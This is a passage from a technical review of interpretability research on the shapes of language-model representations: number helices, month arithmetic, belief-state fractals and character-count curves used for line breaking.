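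On three of the six tasks, however, PCA did better than the helix. For division by 5, even a polynomial with no periodic part matched the helix. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the activations may contain further structure that these tasks need. They could see this only because PCA, one of their baselines, assumes no particular shape.

### Several shapes in one activation

For two-digit numbers, the helix is nearly equivalent to the digit circles plus a line and two circles with shorter periods. The circle for the units digit is exactly the helix's circle with period 10. The circle for the tens digit puts all the numbers from 40 to 49 at one point, while the helix's circle with period 100 spreads them along a short arc. A model that represented only the tens digit would still explain about 97% of the variation around the period-100 circle.

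The extra parts may explain why flipping a single digit worked so poorly. Adding 5 to the units digit changes an even number to an odd one. If Llama 3 8B also represents parity (the circle with period 2) in separate dimensions, then after the flip one circle represents an odd number while the parity circle still represents an even one. The flip also leaves the line at its old value. Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced all these parts together, and their intervention came much closer to the effect of the real activation.

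From 0 to 99, the line and the circle with period 100 are hard to tell apart, because the circle completes just one turn and by itself predicts about 61% of the variation in the number. That is probably why dropping the line from the helix only slightly lowered the helix's effect on addition, from 7.21 to 6.83. The short circles hardly overlap with the line, since they repeat the same positions every ten numbers. One readout can therefore follow the line and another a short circle without interference.

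Any representation that depends only on the last digit repeats every ten numbers, so its Fourier components can only have periods of 10, 5, 10/3, 5/2 and 2. Ten unrelated directions, one for each last digit, would produce all five components at equal strength. Fourier peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 therefore show that the last digit matters, but showing that the digits form circles requires comparing the peaks' relative strengths or running a test like the one with the helix.

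The logarithmic line spans several powers of ten, while the helix stops at 99, just before the jump in GPT-J's first PCA direction. Levy and Geva saw a similar break in Llama 3 8B, where a PCA plot of the numbers up to 999 had one arc for numbers below 100 and another for the rest. A model could easily use one set of dimensions for a number's rough size and another for its digits.

### Six months after August

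Circles are useful for addition because adding two numbers means adding their angles. In GPT-J, according to Kantamneni and Tegmark, attention carries the helices for a and b to the last token, and the MLP blocks of layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for a + b. They call this the *Clock* algorithm, a name that comes from earlier work on small networks. Each circle can follow the usual rule for the cosine of a sum:

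$$\cos\frac{2\pi(a+b)}{T} = \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T}\cos\frac{2\pi b}{T} - \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T}\sin\frac{2\pi b}{T}$$

Months already lie on a circle with period 12, so the same algorithm should suit them well. To find the month six months after August, the model would start at August's angle, 240°, and add half a turn. This gives 420°, which is equivalent to 60°, the angle for February, so the model would never need to compute 8 + 6 = 14.

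*Arithmetic in the Wild* shows that Llama-3.1-8B finds the month six months after August by adding 8 and 6 to get 14, then converting 14 to February. This is less direct than rotating around a circle of months. The model's mistakes also hint that it doesn't use rotation, which would be no harder when the answer falls in the next year. On questions that added up to 24 months, the model was always correct when the sum was 12 or less, but only 55% of the time when the sum was greater.

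The researchers swapped parts of activations between prompts to find where the addition happens. For example, swapping the month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should change the answer to December. They trained a subspace of up to eight dimensions so that swaps within it had the intended effect. This method uses labels to specify what each subspace should do in the computation, but does not assume a shape for the points inside it.

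At the last token, just before the MLP block of layer 18, swapping the starting month worked in 93% of test pairs, and swapping the number of months worked in 98%. Just after that block, the accuracy for the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, but swapping the answer now worked. The pattern was similar for weekdays, hours and ordinary addition, although the two terms of an ordinary sum were harder to separate.

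They then swapped activations between different kinds of question. Inserting the answer subspace from "6+8=" into a question about months should produce February if both use the same sum. At layer 18, such swaps worked about as often as the model normally answers month questions correctly. When they instead inserted the result of "six months after August" into an ordinary addition prompt, the model tended to print 14 or 114. Across all month questions, it printed the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases, and the swap never made a month more likely.

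This second experiment is the best evidence for the intermediate 14. The numbers 2 and 14 fall at the same point on a circle of twelve months, so a subspace that held only that position could not make the model print 14 for one question and 2 for another. Even when Llama had given the wrong month, as it may for "twenty months after October", the swap revealed the correct sum (here 30) 63% of the time, which means that in those cases Llama had added correctly but converted the sum to the wrong month.

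The researchers also used circular regression to look for the circle itself. At the token that names the month or day, they found it throughout the model. At the last token, they did not reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25, although the answer had begun to emerge by layer 18. The delay fits the account that the model computes a sum and converts it later, but it is weak evidence on its own. The regression searched only the top five PCA directions, and in Mistral 7B, Engels and colleagues could see the answer's circle only after they subtracted the effects of the starting day and the number. The regression could have missed a faint circle at layer 18 for the same reason. The swaps avoid this weakness because they don't depend on which directions vary most.

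### Scanning 150 periods

If the model adds calendar terms as ordinary numbers, it may use the same periodic features. *Arithmetic in the Wild* trained linear readouts on addition prompts to predict the cosine and sine of the sum for every whole-number period from 1 to 150. Clear signals appeared at periods 2, 5, 10 and 20. Longer periods also gave strong signals, but these spread over many neighbouring values. The paper kept 50 and 100 partly because they suit base 10.

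Such a scan fixes the family of shapes but leaves the period open. Testing only period 12 might have produced a moderate score that looked like confirmation, whereas the scan also allows a comparison with period 10. It can still find only waves in the sum, and it omits fractional periods such as 10/3 and 5/2, which would help to distinguish circles from unrelated directions for the ten digits.

The test also has a gap for months. The readouts were trained on addition prompts, in which nothing repeats every twelve, so period 12 had little chance of doing best. A scan trained on the month questions would have been a more direct comparison. The researchers instead checked whether the readouts from addition could steer the answers to calendar questions. They changed the positions on the circles to those of a new sum and left everything else unchanged. For example, to change the sum in "four months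 after March" from 7 to 6, they set each circle to its position for 6 and expected the answer to be June.

On average, this moved the answer to the intended month, day or hour. But they had to enlarge each circle tenfold, and the results varied a good deal between prompts. For example, steering worked well for "seven months after January" but largely failed for "three months after January". They take this to mean that the periodic features at layer 18 may not fully determine what later layers do.

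### The same 28 neurons

The neurons, the individual units of an MLP block, link months and base 10 more directly. Each neuron in layer 18 adds a fixed direction to the activation, scaled by how strongly it responds. The researchers scored each neuron's direction from 0 to 1 by how much of it lies in the answer subspace for addition. They kept the 28 neurons that scored above 0.4, about 0.2% of the block. They then repeated the selection with the subspaces for months, weekdays and hours. All 16 neurons for months were among the 28, as were all 15 for weekdays and 25 of the 26 for hours.

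This selection doesn't have the problem with the scan, since the month subspace came from month prompts and involved no choice of period. The neurons nevertheless fell into groups that respond every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 steps of the sum, and each group writes to the circle with the matching period. For questions that add at most one full cycle, accuracy changed as follows when the researchers switched off parts of the block:

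| Task | Unchanged | Only the 28 neurons on | Only the 28 neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 94.6% | 86.4% | 24.1% |
| Months | 81.3% | 77.8% | 36.8% |
| Weekdays | 91.8% | 89.8% | 40.8% |
| Hours | 93.1% | 80.6% | 50.7% |

The model kept most of its accuracy when only these few neurons in the block were left on, so removing them is unlikely to have merely damaged the model in some general way.

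For "six months after August" (8 + 6 = 14), the neurons with period 10 together point to 4 on their circle, and those with period 5 also point to 4. The two neurons with period 2 indicate an even number. A circle with period 20 separates 14 from 4, which is on the opposite side. The period-2 neurons seem to sharpen the result. When the researchers switched off only those two, probability moved from the right answers to their neighbours, which have the wrong parity.

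Many of the neurons also suit the rule for adding angles, which consists of products of one factor from each angle. Each neuron multiplies two inputs, and in about 17 of the 28, one input depends mainly on the starting month, day or hour and the other on the number to add. The researchers suggest that this split helps the model combine the two terms, but they don't derive the full sum from it.

The account fits weekdays less well. Swaps between weekday questions and addition made sense only if Monday counted as 5, but steering worked best with Saturday as 0, which would make Monday 2. The researchers say they don't understand how the model numbers the days. They also don't explain how it turns 14 into February, and they studied only one model.

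### What the weekday circle does

This is consistent with the weekday interventions in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, in which moving the starting day around the fitted circle changed the answer. Engels and colleagues moved the starting day at the token that names it, before the model had added anything, so the total would change wherever the addition takes place.

The layers at which these effects occur are consistent with this interpretation. In Llama-3.1-8B, replacing the activation at the starting day lost its effect after layers 15 to 17, as those interventions did, and the sum appeared at the last token at layer 18. The circle can therefore represent the day named in the prompt even if the model does the addition elsewhere. A second circle appears later, after the model converts the sum back to a day.

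The addition uses circles with the periods of decimal numbers. A researcher who knew only that months lie on a circle and that small networks add by rotation could reasonably have expected the addition to rotate around the year. Both facts were correct, and the interventions on the month circle were valid, but none of this established that the circle representing the input month also carried out the addition.

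### Final digits and decades

Representations of years have base-10 structure that the usual labelled fits leave out. Tiblias and colleagues fitted 20th-century events to a semicircle, and Engels and colleagues found a circle in GPT-2 for the years of that century. Neither shape represents the last digit of a year. A feature that repeats every ten years averages out over each decade, so it is almost uncorrelated with position on an arc that spans the century and would count as noise in a fit to that arc.

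Bhalla and colleagues found this pattern in the latents of sparse autoencoders trained on Llama-3.1-8B. They compared five types of autoencoder and plotted how each one's top ten latents for representing years responded to different years. In most of the autoencoders, some latents responded to the final digit, so they became active once every ten years, while others carried information about the decade. A shape with both kinds of information would look more like the number helix than an arc, with a short cycle repeating along a longer path.

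The evidence is only partly label-free. The autoencoders learned their latents without labels, but the researchers chose years as the variable and plotted the latents against it. However, they did not have to propose final digits in advance, which a labelled fit to an arc would have required.

The latents may also reflect how a year is split into tokens. Llama-3.1-8B has single tokens only for numbers up to 999, so it splits 1975 into "197", which gives the decade, and "5", the final digit. A latent that responds every ten years may be detecting the token "5" rather than a feature of the year. Modell's experiment provides independent support for decade features, because the functions that picked out decades came from the names of songs, films and books, with no year in the text. A similar test for the final digit would need inputs that imply a year without stating it.

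## Belief states: a fractal predicted before it was measured

Researchers took the shapes they fitted to weekdays, dates and numbers mostly from earlier plots, psychology or everyday knowledge of calendars and digits. The best case so far for starting from a hypothesis is *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024), which instead calculated a shape from the rules that had generated a network's training data, then found it in the network's activations by linear regression. The shape was a *fractal*, a pattern made of smaller copies of itself.

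### A process with hidden states

A *hidden Markov process* generates text using a few internal states that a reader never sees. The main process in the study, Mess3, has three states and emits the letters A, B and C. At each step it stays in its current state with probability 0.9 or moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05, then emits a letter. State 1 emits A with probability 0.85 and each of the other letters with probability 0.075. States 2 and 3 favour B and C respectively, with the same probabilities.

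Someone who knows these rules but sees only the letters can't be sure of the current state. They can only work out a *belief state*, the probability of each hidden state given the letters so far. Three probabilities that add up to 1 correspond to a point in a triangle. At each corner one state has probability 1, and at the centre all three are equally likely. The triangle is an example of a *simplex*, and a process with four states would have a tetrahedron instead.

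Suppose the reader starts at the centre and sees an A. The belief becomes (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). If the next letter is B, the reader first allows for a possible move between states, then multiplies by each state's probability of emitting B, and finally divides by the sum so that the result adds up to 1:

| Step | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief after A | 0.85 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
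| After a possible move | 0.7725 | 0.1138 | 0.1138 |
| Times the probability of B | 0.0579 | 0.0967 | 0.0085 |
| Divided by the sum (0.1632) | 0.355 | 0.593 | 0.052 |

For example, the 0.7725 is 0.85 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.05. In general, if η is the old belief and T⁽ˣ⁾ is the matrix of probabilities for moving from each state to each other state while emitting the letter x, the new belief is

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}}$$

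where multiplying by the column of ones, **1**, adds up the entries.

Each letter therefore moves every possible belief to a new place. An A squeezes the whole triangle into a smaller triangle near the corner for state 1, and B and C do the same near the other two corners. The last letter determines which of these three slightly overlapping triangles contains the belief, and the last two letters narrow it down to one of nine still smaller ones. Repeating this produces a pattern made of three shrunken, distorted copies of itself.

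### Finding the fractal

Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer to predict the next letter in sequences from Mess3. It had four layers, activations of 64 numbers and a context of ten letters, and it never saw a state or a belief. For each sequence, they calculated the correct belief b and fitted a linear map from the final layer's activation a:

$$\min_{W,\,c} \sum_i \left\| b_i - (W a_i + c) \right\|^2$$

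The projected activations closely reproduced the fractal, with a mean squared error of 0.0004, or a typical error of about 0.02. The result therefore confirms the larger levels of the pattern but can't confirm detail finer than about 0.02.

This regression had far less freedom than the weekday regression. A belief has two free coordinates, so the map from 64 dimensions has 130 free coefficients, but there are up to 88,572 different sequences of one to ten letters. Many of those sequences lead to nearly the same belief, so the difference in freedom is smaller than these counts suggest, though it remains.

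The error was similar when they fitted the map to 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled which belief belonged to which sequence, the regression mapped every point to the centre of the triangle, even though the targets still formed the same fractal. They also repeated the analysis at several stages of training. The fractal emerged gradually, so the architecture and the random starting weights can't explain it.

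### Different beliefs, same prediction

In Mess3, the network may represent only the probabilities of the next letter, rather than the belief itself. A network trained to predict the next letter has to compute these probabilities, and in Mess3 they determine the belief. If p is the probability of state 1, the next letter is A with probability 0.114 + 0.659p. The three letter probabilities therefore trace out the same fractal on a smaller scale. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) emphasise in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* that no linear readout can distinguish the two explanations for this process.

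Shai and colleagues' second process, RRXOR, can. It emits two random bits, then a third that is 0 if the first two match and 1 if they differ, and starts again. For a reader who knows where each group of three begins, the next bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 at the start of a group, after a first bit of 0, and after a first bit of 1. But after a first bit of 0, the third bit will equal the second, while after a 1 it will be the opposite. A network that kept only its next-bit probabilities would represent these three situations identically, although different sequences can follow them.

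The arrangement of the activations matched the arrangement of the beliefs with an R² of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for the next-token predictions. The network therefore represents more than its next prediction. This geometry appeared only when Shai and colleagues joined the activations from all the layers. That makes sense because the last layer needs only the next prediction, while earlier layers can keep other information for later use.

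Joining the layers also gave the regression more freedom. Four layers provide 256 numbers per sequence, and there are at most 2,046 sequences of up to ten bits. The best safeguard is again the comparison across training, in which the regression error fell as the network's predictions improved.

### A derived shape and a borrowed one

The fractal comes from *computational mechanics*, a theory of optimal prediction. In this theory, an optimal predictor must distinguish any two histories that imply different futures, and belief states do this. The theory gives the simplex, its dimension and the update rule in closed form. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) notes that this makes claims about representations quantifiable.

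A circle chosen after looking at the data, or borrowed from an earlier plot, is easier to match than the fractal because it has little detail. For the fractal, the theory predicts a position for each of thousands of sequences before anyone examines the network. Changing the probabilities in Mess3 changes the fractal, so the theory also predicts how the shape should differ between two training sets. For the calendar, the closest equivalent is Karkada and colleagues' derivation of the month circle from word statistics.

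The prediction could also have failed. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer with hand-set weights that solves RRXOR perfectly but does not represent the beliefs linearly. The theory specifies which information an optimal predictor needs. Linear representation is an additional assumption, which happened to hold in the trained networks.

Other work has found further limits to the theory's predictions. In *Constrained Belief Updating and Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues report that intermediate layers contain fractals related to, but distinct from, those of an optimal predictor. They attribute the difference to the transformer architecture's constraints on belief updates. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) adds that the theory does not predict how a network generalises to sequences left out of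 training.

A shape derived from theory can still be too narrow. Simplex, the research organisation where several of these researchers work, acknowledges in its *Simplex progress report July 2025* (2025) that its early work implied activations should lie in a simplex. A broader version of the theory allows other convex shapes, and the group found that networks represent those too, so a fit that accepted only simplices would have missed them.

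### The other 62 dimensions

The Mess3 regression keeps two dimensions out of 64. The rest might contain recent letters, the position in the sequence or a second, curved copy of the belief, and none of these would affect the score. The regression also doesn't show how the network computes the belief. Shai and colleagues say they did not test whether the network performs Bayesian updates.

A later experiment examined nearly all the variation in the activations. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) combined five independent processes, with three states or dimensions each, into a single stream of tokens. A network could represent one combined belief about all five, which takes 242 dimensions, or five separate beliefs, which takes 10 in total. The researchers derived both possibilities in advance and counted the dimensions with PCA, which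 needs no labels.

During training, the number of dimensions needed to explain 95% of the variance fell to about 10, whereas the combined representation would have needed 135. The main network had only 120 numbers per activation, so it could not have held the full combined representation, but networks with 480 gave similar results. These results leave little room for other large structures, although a small one could be hidden in the remaining 5% of the variance.

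### Beliefs in pretrained language models

Balcells and colleagues looked for the same geometry in six open language models that had not been trained for the task. They prompted the models with sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov processes, 30 of which they had designed. At the best layer, linear readouts recovered the beliefs with an R² of 0.83 to 0.99 on held-out positions. With shuffled beliefs, the R² was extremely low.

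Another of their controls showed that these scores overstate the case. They gave the models sequences in which each letter was random or depended only on the previous letter, then tried to read out the belief that the full process would assign to the last few letters. This worked surprisingly well for three of the four families of processes, probably because a large activation records recent letters in enough detail for a readout to reconstruct much of the belief. The better evidence is that sequences from the full process scored higher in most cases, and the margin was larger where the theory predicted it would be.

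In two of the families, the activations also predicted the beliefs better than the true next-token probabilities or their logarithms did, which counts against the simpler explanation that Mess3 does not rule out. The researchers then replaced the represented belief with a different one. In later layers, this moved the models' predictions towards those implied by the new belief, whereas inserting a random belief did not. They concede that the part of the belief that encodes the next token might explain this result.

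In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) studied a different kind of belief. They prompted Llama-3.2-1B with numbers drawn from a normal distribution, and after about 100 numbers its predictions roughly matched that distribution. They varied the mean from 300 to 700, then the standard deviation from 20 to 200, and plotted the activations with PCA. Varying either one produced a smooth curve.

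When they steered in a straight line from a mean of 300 to one of 700, the model's predictions spread out too widely along the way. Steering along the curve kept the spread closer to its original value. This result is useful for steering, but it is a much weaker test than the fractal was, because varying one quantity smoothly will usually produce some curve, and the researchers described this curve's shape after measuring it rather than deriving it beforehand.

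*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) used a known process to generate text closer to ordinary language. Gemma-2-2B wrote 400,000 short documents while being steered along one of eight unrelated directions. A hidden process determined the active direction and could move only between neighbours on a ring. A new transformer trained on the text represented the correct beliefs with an R² of 0.49. But a control network trained on text in which the process could jump to any of the eight directions reached 0.41, so most of the score did not depend on the ring.

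Jerpelea also asked whether the eight states themselves, as distinct from the beliefs, lay on a ring. PCA of their centroids showed a perfect ring, but it was an artefact. The state always changed to a neighbouring one, and shortly after a change the text still contained traces of the previous state, which pulled neighbouring centroids together. When he used only text from before the first change, the ring disappeared from the first two PCA directions.

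He then fitted a circle to these cleaner centroids in all 2,520 possible orders. The true order fitted best, and it did not stand out in either control network. The weekday studies lacked this test with scrambled orders. The circle explained 38% of the variation between centroids, compared with an expected 2/7, or 29%, for a random order, so the ring is probably real but far from dominant.

### Simplices without labels

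Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched for simplices without specifying the beliefs in advance. He grouped sparse autoencoder latents whose decoder directions shared a low-dimensional subspace, then rebuilt the activations from one group at a time. He used a second network, AANet, to find extreme points in each group's rebuilt activations and describe every other point as a mixture of them. If three extreme points were enough to describe the activations well, the group was a candidate triangle.

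He first tried this on a small transformer trained on five combined processes, three of them versions of Mess3. The search found a separate group for each process, and the groups predicted the correct beliefs with R² values from 0.31 to 0.89, averaging 0.61. That average comes from the best of many settings, and he used the known beliefs both to score the groups and to choose the settings. Nobody could choose settings this way in a model whose beliefs are unknown.

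In Gemma-2-9B, the search produced 13 candidates, 11 with three corners and two with four. To guard against chance simplices, Levinson sorted the latents into random groups of the same sizes and screened them the same way. Three of these groups passed. He also checked whether a point's position in the simplex predicted the model's next-token probabilities better than any single latent in the group. If each latent only covers its own region, the best one should predict as well as the position does.

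Five of the 13 candidates passed this second test, either near the corners or in the interior, and none of the three random groups did. (One table caption mentions a random group that passed, but the numbers in the table contradict it.) Levinson calls this contrast his central result, but three random groups are too few to make it strong evidence. If candidates and random groups were equally likely to pass, all five groups that passed would still be candidates about 29% of the time.

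The test also isn't specific to simplices. A position in a triangle has two free coordinates, so it may predict better than one latent whenever the group carries two-dimensional information, whether its shape is a triangle, a disc or a ring. A fairer test would compare the position with two latents, or with two PCA coordinates from the same group.

The best-supported candidate has six latents and seems to separate third-person, first-person and second-person text. Steering towards its corners produced the intended kind of text more often than steering with any other group, scoring 0.419 against at most 0.358 for the random groups. But its second-person corner was hard to recognise even in unsteered text, and its advantage in prediction disappeared in the interior of the triangle, where a mixture of beliefs should matter most.

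Levinson does not claim to have confirmed that any of these groups represents a belief. Label-free search has partly recovered known belief geometries in a small network, but has not yet recovered a confirmed one in a pretrained language model. Confirming one would require text in which the correct belief is known at each token. Balcells and colleagues used prompts of this kind, but they applied only labelled readouts and left label-free methods to future work.

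## Character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Levinson could not confirm his triangles partly because nobody knows the correct belief at each token of ordinary text. A character count is much easier to check because a short program can compute it for any token. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) combined the two approaches to study such a count in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a closed model from Anthropic. They identified the variable from learned latents, then sorted activations by its value and found a curve.

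### Where a line has to end

Emails, source code and court rulings often have a fixed maximum line width, so a line ends before the first word that would not fit. To predict the break, a model needs the number of characters already in the line, the maximum line width and the length of the next word. The input doesn't include any of these numbers, because it is only a list of tokens of varying length.

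In the main example, the lines are about 50 characters wide and the current line is "element with atomic number 13, also called", which has 42 characters. The next word, "aluminum", would bring the line to 51, so the correct prediction is a line break. In a second prompt from Gurnee and colleagues, the atomic number is 50, so the next word is "tin", which fits.

The researchers removed the line breaks from a collection of prose and wrapped it again at widths from 15 to 150 characters, in steps of 5. By the third line, the model predicted line breaks in the right places with high probability.

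### From failed readouts to a curve

The team first worked without latents, to test whether latents were worth using. They trained readouts and swapped activations between prompts, but made little progress. In hindsight, they had been predicting the wrong quantities, such as a mixture of token position and line width. They also didn't expect the model to represent line width only at newline tokens, and they started with regressions onto a single direction.

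They then used a *crosscoder* with 10 million latents. A crosscoder is a relative of the sparse autoencoder whose latents can each span several layers. For the aluminum prompt, they drew an *attribution graph*, a diagram of how latents excite or inhibit one another to produce a prediction. At the word "called", the graph contained one latent that responded when the line had 35 to 55 characters and another that responded at 45 to 65. Other latents responded to the width of the previous line.

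Even with these leads, the researchers were at first confused by dozens of latents related to line breaks. They could not tell how the latents differed by reading the passages that activated them. The differences became clear only in the rewrapped text, where the researchers could average each latent's activity at every count. Ten latents had smooth profiles that varied strongly with the count. The researchers had therefore used the crosscoder to find the variable and the first members of the family, but they needed labels to identify the whole family.

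Finally, the researchers averaged the layer-2 activations at each character count from 1 to 150 and ran PCA on the 150 averages. Six directions captured 95% of the variation, and in the first three the averages formed a twisting curve that resembles a helix. The researchers had not chosen this shape in advance, but they found it only after sorting the activations by count.

The label-free part of the work also started from a hypothesis, though not one about shape. The researchers chose a task and a prompt, and the attribution graph included only latents that affected one prediction. This is probably why they noticed the family of ten latents, since someone browsing 10 million latents would have had little reason to stop at these.

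### Ten latents along the curve

Each of the ten latents covers a range of counts, and the ranges get wider as the count increases. At most counts two latents are active, one fading as the other grows. When the researchers rebuilt the activations from these ten latents alone, the averages closely followed the curve, with slight kinks near the decoder directions.

Crosscoders of different sizes learned latents with very similar ranges, so the division into ranges does not seem arbitrary. Bhalla and colleagues found less orderly coverage for other concepts. Some ranges had several latents. For example, three latents responded at about 20 to 45 characters: one for lines of any width, one mainly for wide lines, and one mainly near the end of a line.

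After layer 1, a linear readout predicted the character count with an R² of 0.985. Gurnee and colleagues point out that this doesn't mean the counts lie along a straight line, so anyone who had only fitted a regression would have missed the curve. The readout is also less precise than its R² suggests. With counts spread evenly from 1 to 150, an R² of 0.985 leaves a typical error of about five characters, enough to put a line break in the wrong place. A classifier with a separate output for each count also had a typical error of five, which suggests that the activations themselves are noisy.

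### Why the curve bends

Suppose a model has to distinguish 150 counts while keeping every activation within a distance of 1 from some central point. If the counts are spaced evenly along a straight line, the line can be at most 2 long, so neighbouring counts are only about 0.013 apart and a little noise will mix them up. A longer line would separate them better, but it would require very large activations for some counts. Transformers also rescale activations before each block reads them, which cancels much of the benefit of the extra length.

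A circle of radius 1 has a length of 2π, so 150 counts around it are 0.042 apart. With more dimensions, the curve can bend back and forth and fit still more length into the same space. A simple example in six dimensions combines three circles, which turn at one, two and three times the same speed as the count increases:

$$v(t) = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{3}}\,\big(\cos t,\ \sin t,\ \cos 2t,\ \sin 2t,\ \cos 3t,\ \sin 3t\big)$$

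Every point is still at a distance of 1 from the centre, but neighbouring counts are now 0.090 apart, more than twice as far as on the circle and nearly seven times as far as on the line. The fastest circle alone would separate neighbours even better, but it would put counts 50 apart at the same point. The slower circles distinguish those, just as an hour hand distinguishes times that look the same on the minute hand. (This example is a closed loop to keep the formula simple, whereas real counts have a first and a last value.)

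The bends also affect the similarity between distant counts. If two points on this curve differ by an angle Δ, their cosine similarity is

$$\tfrac{1}{3}\left(\cos\Delta + \cos 2\Delta + \cos 3\Delta\right)$$

It falls from 1 to 0 when the counts are about 19 apart, reaches −0.44 when they are about 31 apart, and returns to 0 when they are 50 apart. Gurnee and colleagues saw this kind of rise and fall, which they call *ringing*, in the similarities between the centroids, between the readouts for different counts, and between the decoder directions of the ten latents.

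They reproduced the ringing without a language model. They took 150 vectors arranged in a loop, each similar only to its neighbours, and found the best approximation in five dimensions. It showed the same ringing, because a few slow waves can't reproduce a narrow peak without ripples on either side. We would therefore expect ripples whenever a network packs a smoothly changing quantity into a few dimensions, so we learn little from them about counting in particular. The more specific finding is that the model fits 150 counts almost entirely into six dimensions.

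### Comparing the count with the line width

The line width has a curve of its own, at the newline tokens. To compare the two, the model uses attention heads, the parts of an attention block that decide which earlier tokens to read from. A head multiplies the current token's activation by one matrix and an earlier token's activation by another, then takes the dot product:

$$\text{score}(i,k) = (W_Q\,c_i)\cdot(W_K\,w_k)$$

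Here c_i is the vector for a count of i characters and w_k is the vector for a line width of k. Gurnee and colleagues found that count and width vectors have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25 before the multiplication. In one *boundary head*, the matrices rotate the curves so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width, and the similarity rises to almost 1. The head therefore attends to the newline when the current line is nearly full, whatever the width.

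Gurnee and colleagues argue that this comparison requires more than one dimension. If the count i and the width k were each represented by a single number, their dot product would be proportional to i × k, which has no peak where i and k match. This argument is weaker than the one about spacing, because if the activations also contain a constant, a head can take the dot product of (i, 1) and (1, −k), which is i − k and rises steadily as the line fills up. But counts on a straight line would still be too close together for a precise comparison.

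One boundary head is not enough, because its output is similar when 5 and when 17 characters remain. Two more heads in the same layer have different offsets, and the sum of all three outputs separates the values clearly. This sum follows a curve in two dimensions, which capture 92% of the variation. After finding one head, the team correctly predicted from the geometry that there had to be others, because a single head's output was nearly one-dimensional and couldn't produce the curve alone.

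In its late layers, the model represents the number of characters remaining on the line and the length of the next word in almost perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. In real text, this boundary distinguished line breaks from other tokens with an AUC of 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### Changing the count

The researchers first tested whether the model uses the curve's subspace by setting the activation's component in that subspace to zero in one early layer. Predictions became much worse where the next token was a newline and hardly changed elsewhere.

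They then changed the count in the aluminum prompt from 42 to other values c:

$$a' = a - \mu_{42} + \mu_c$$

where a is the original activation and μ_c is the centroid for count c. They did this at the last two tokens and in three early layers. Replacing only the six-dimensional part was enough to change whether the model broke the line. A similar replacement in the two-dimensional subspace for characters remaining also controlled the break.

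Like the weekday interventions, these results are stronger evidence for the subspace than for the shape inside it, because swapping centroids could work however the 150 points were arranged.

Another experiment changed the prompt instead of using the centroids. The team noticed that some heads involved in counting also attend to the string "@@", which marks positions in *git diffs*, a format that lists changes to code. Inserting "@@" into the aluminum prompt, without changing the line length, drew these heads' attention away from the previous newline and disrupted the prediction. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tried had a moderate effect. The few that were much more disruptive mostly came from code or served as delimiters. A string's effect on the prediction correlated with how much attention it drew away from the newline.

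### The cost of many pieces

Gurnee and colleagues treat the latents and the curve as two descriptions of the same representation. The latents describe it correctly but split it into many pieces, and the researchers call the extra work of understanding those pieces a "complexity tax". For example, if the line width also had ten latents, fully describing the boundary head through latents would require 100 separate interactions between count and width, while in terms of the curves the head performs one rotation.

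The simpler description requires knowing what varies along the curve. The researchers needed the character count at every token to compute the centroids. They had no comparable variable for the steps that lead to the word "aluminum", so they described those steps with latents alone. They present their curve as proof that such simplifications exist, not as a general way to find them, and call for methods that work without labels.

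### Line breaks in open models

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) repeated the measurements in several families of open models, using web text wrapped at 150 characters. Gemma-2-9B correctly predicted 77.9% of the line breaks, while no GPT-2 model got more than 19.7%. In Llama-3.1-8B, three PCA directions captured 97.1% of the variation among the centroids, and sparse autoencoder latents again responded to different ranges of counts. Automatically written descriptions of these latents often didn't mention their role in counting, so a researcher searching by description could overlook them.

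The R² of the linear readout was a poor predictor of which models could do the task. It reached 0.744 in Pythia-160m, which predicted only 36.1% of the breaks. It never exceeded 0.491 in Gemma-3-4B, although the Gemma 3 models predicted between 63.9% and 75.1% of them.

The replications also give a reason for caution about the word "helix". In Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, T-Tech found that the curve completes one turn in about 155 characters, close to the text's width of 150 characters. Either the models stretch the turn to fit the line, or the turn partly reflects the range of counts chosen for the PCA. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) fitted an ideal helix to Llama-3.1-8B in three dimensions. It explained 69% of the variation for counts from 20 to 150 but only 18% when they extended the range to 300, because the curve did not make a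 second turn in those dimensions.

Todd and colleagues found the three dimensions by fitting readouts to a cosine, a sine and a straight line. Deleting these dimensions had little effect for lines up to 150 characters wide. Deleting the top three PCA directions of the centroids instead raised the average error at a width of 150 from 7.6 to 22.5 characters. The directions that best matched the expected shape therefore had less effect on the model's performance than the top PCA directions.

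They also trained a small set of added weights to push the model's activations towards the ideal helix, without training on the correct line breaks. This reduced the average error over all widths from 13.5 to 7.3 characters. But training the weights to make the activations give the count as a plain number reduced the error to 7.9, so most of the improvement did not depend on the helix.

### Would anyone have measured the count?

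Even without the latents, someone would probably have regressed on character count, because the task obviously requires it. They would likely have got a score like 0.985 and concluded that the model counts along a line. The separate representation of line width, found only at newline tokens, would have been harder to guess, and without it there is no second curve for the boundary heads to align. The latents alone would have left the researchers with dozens of vaguely similar units. The researchers think they probably could not have reached a clear account without the latents, although this is one team's judgement of its own early attempts.

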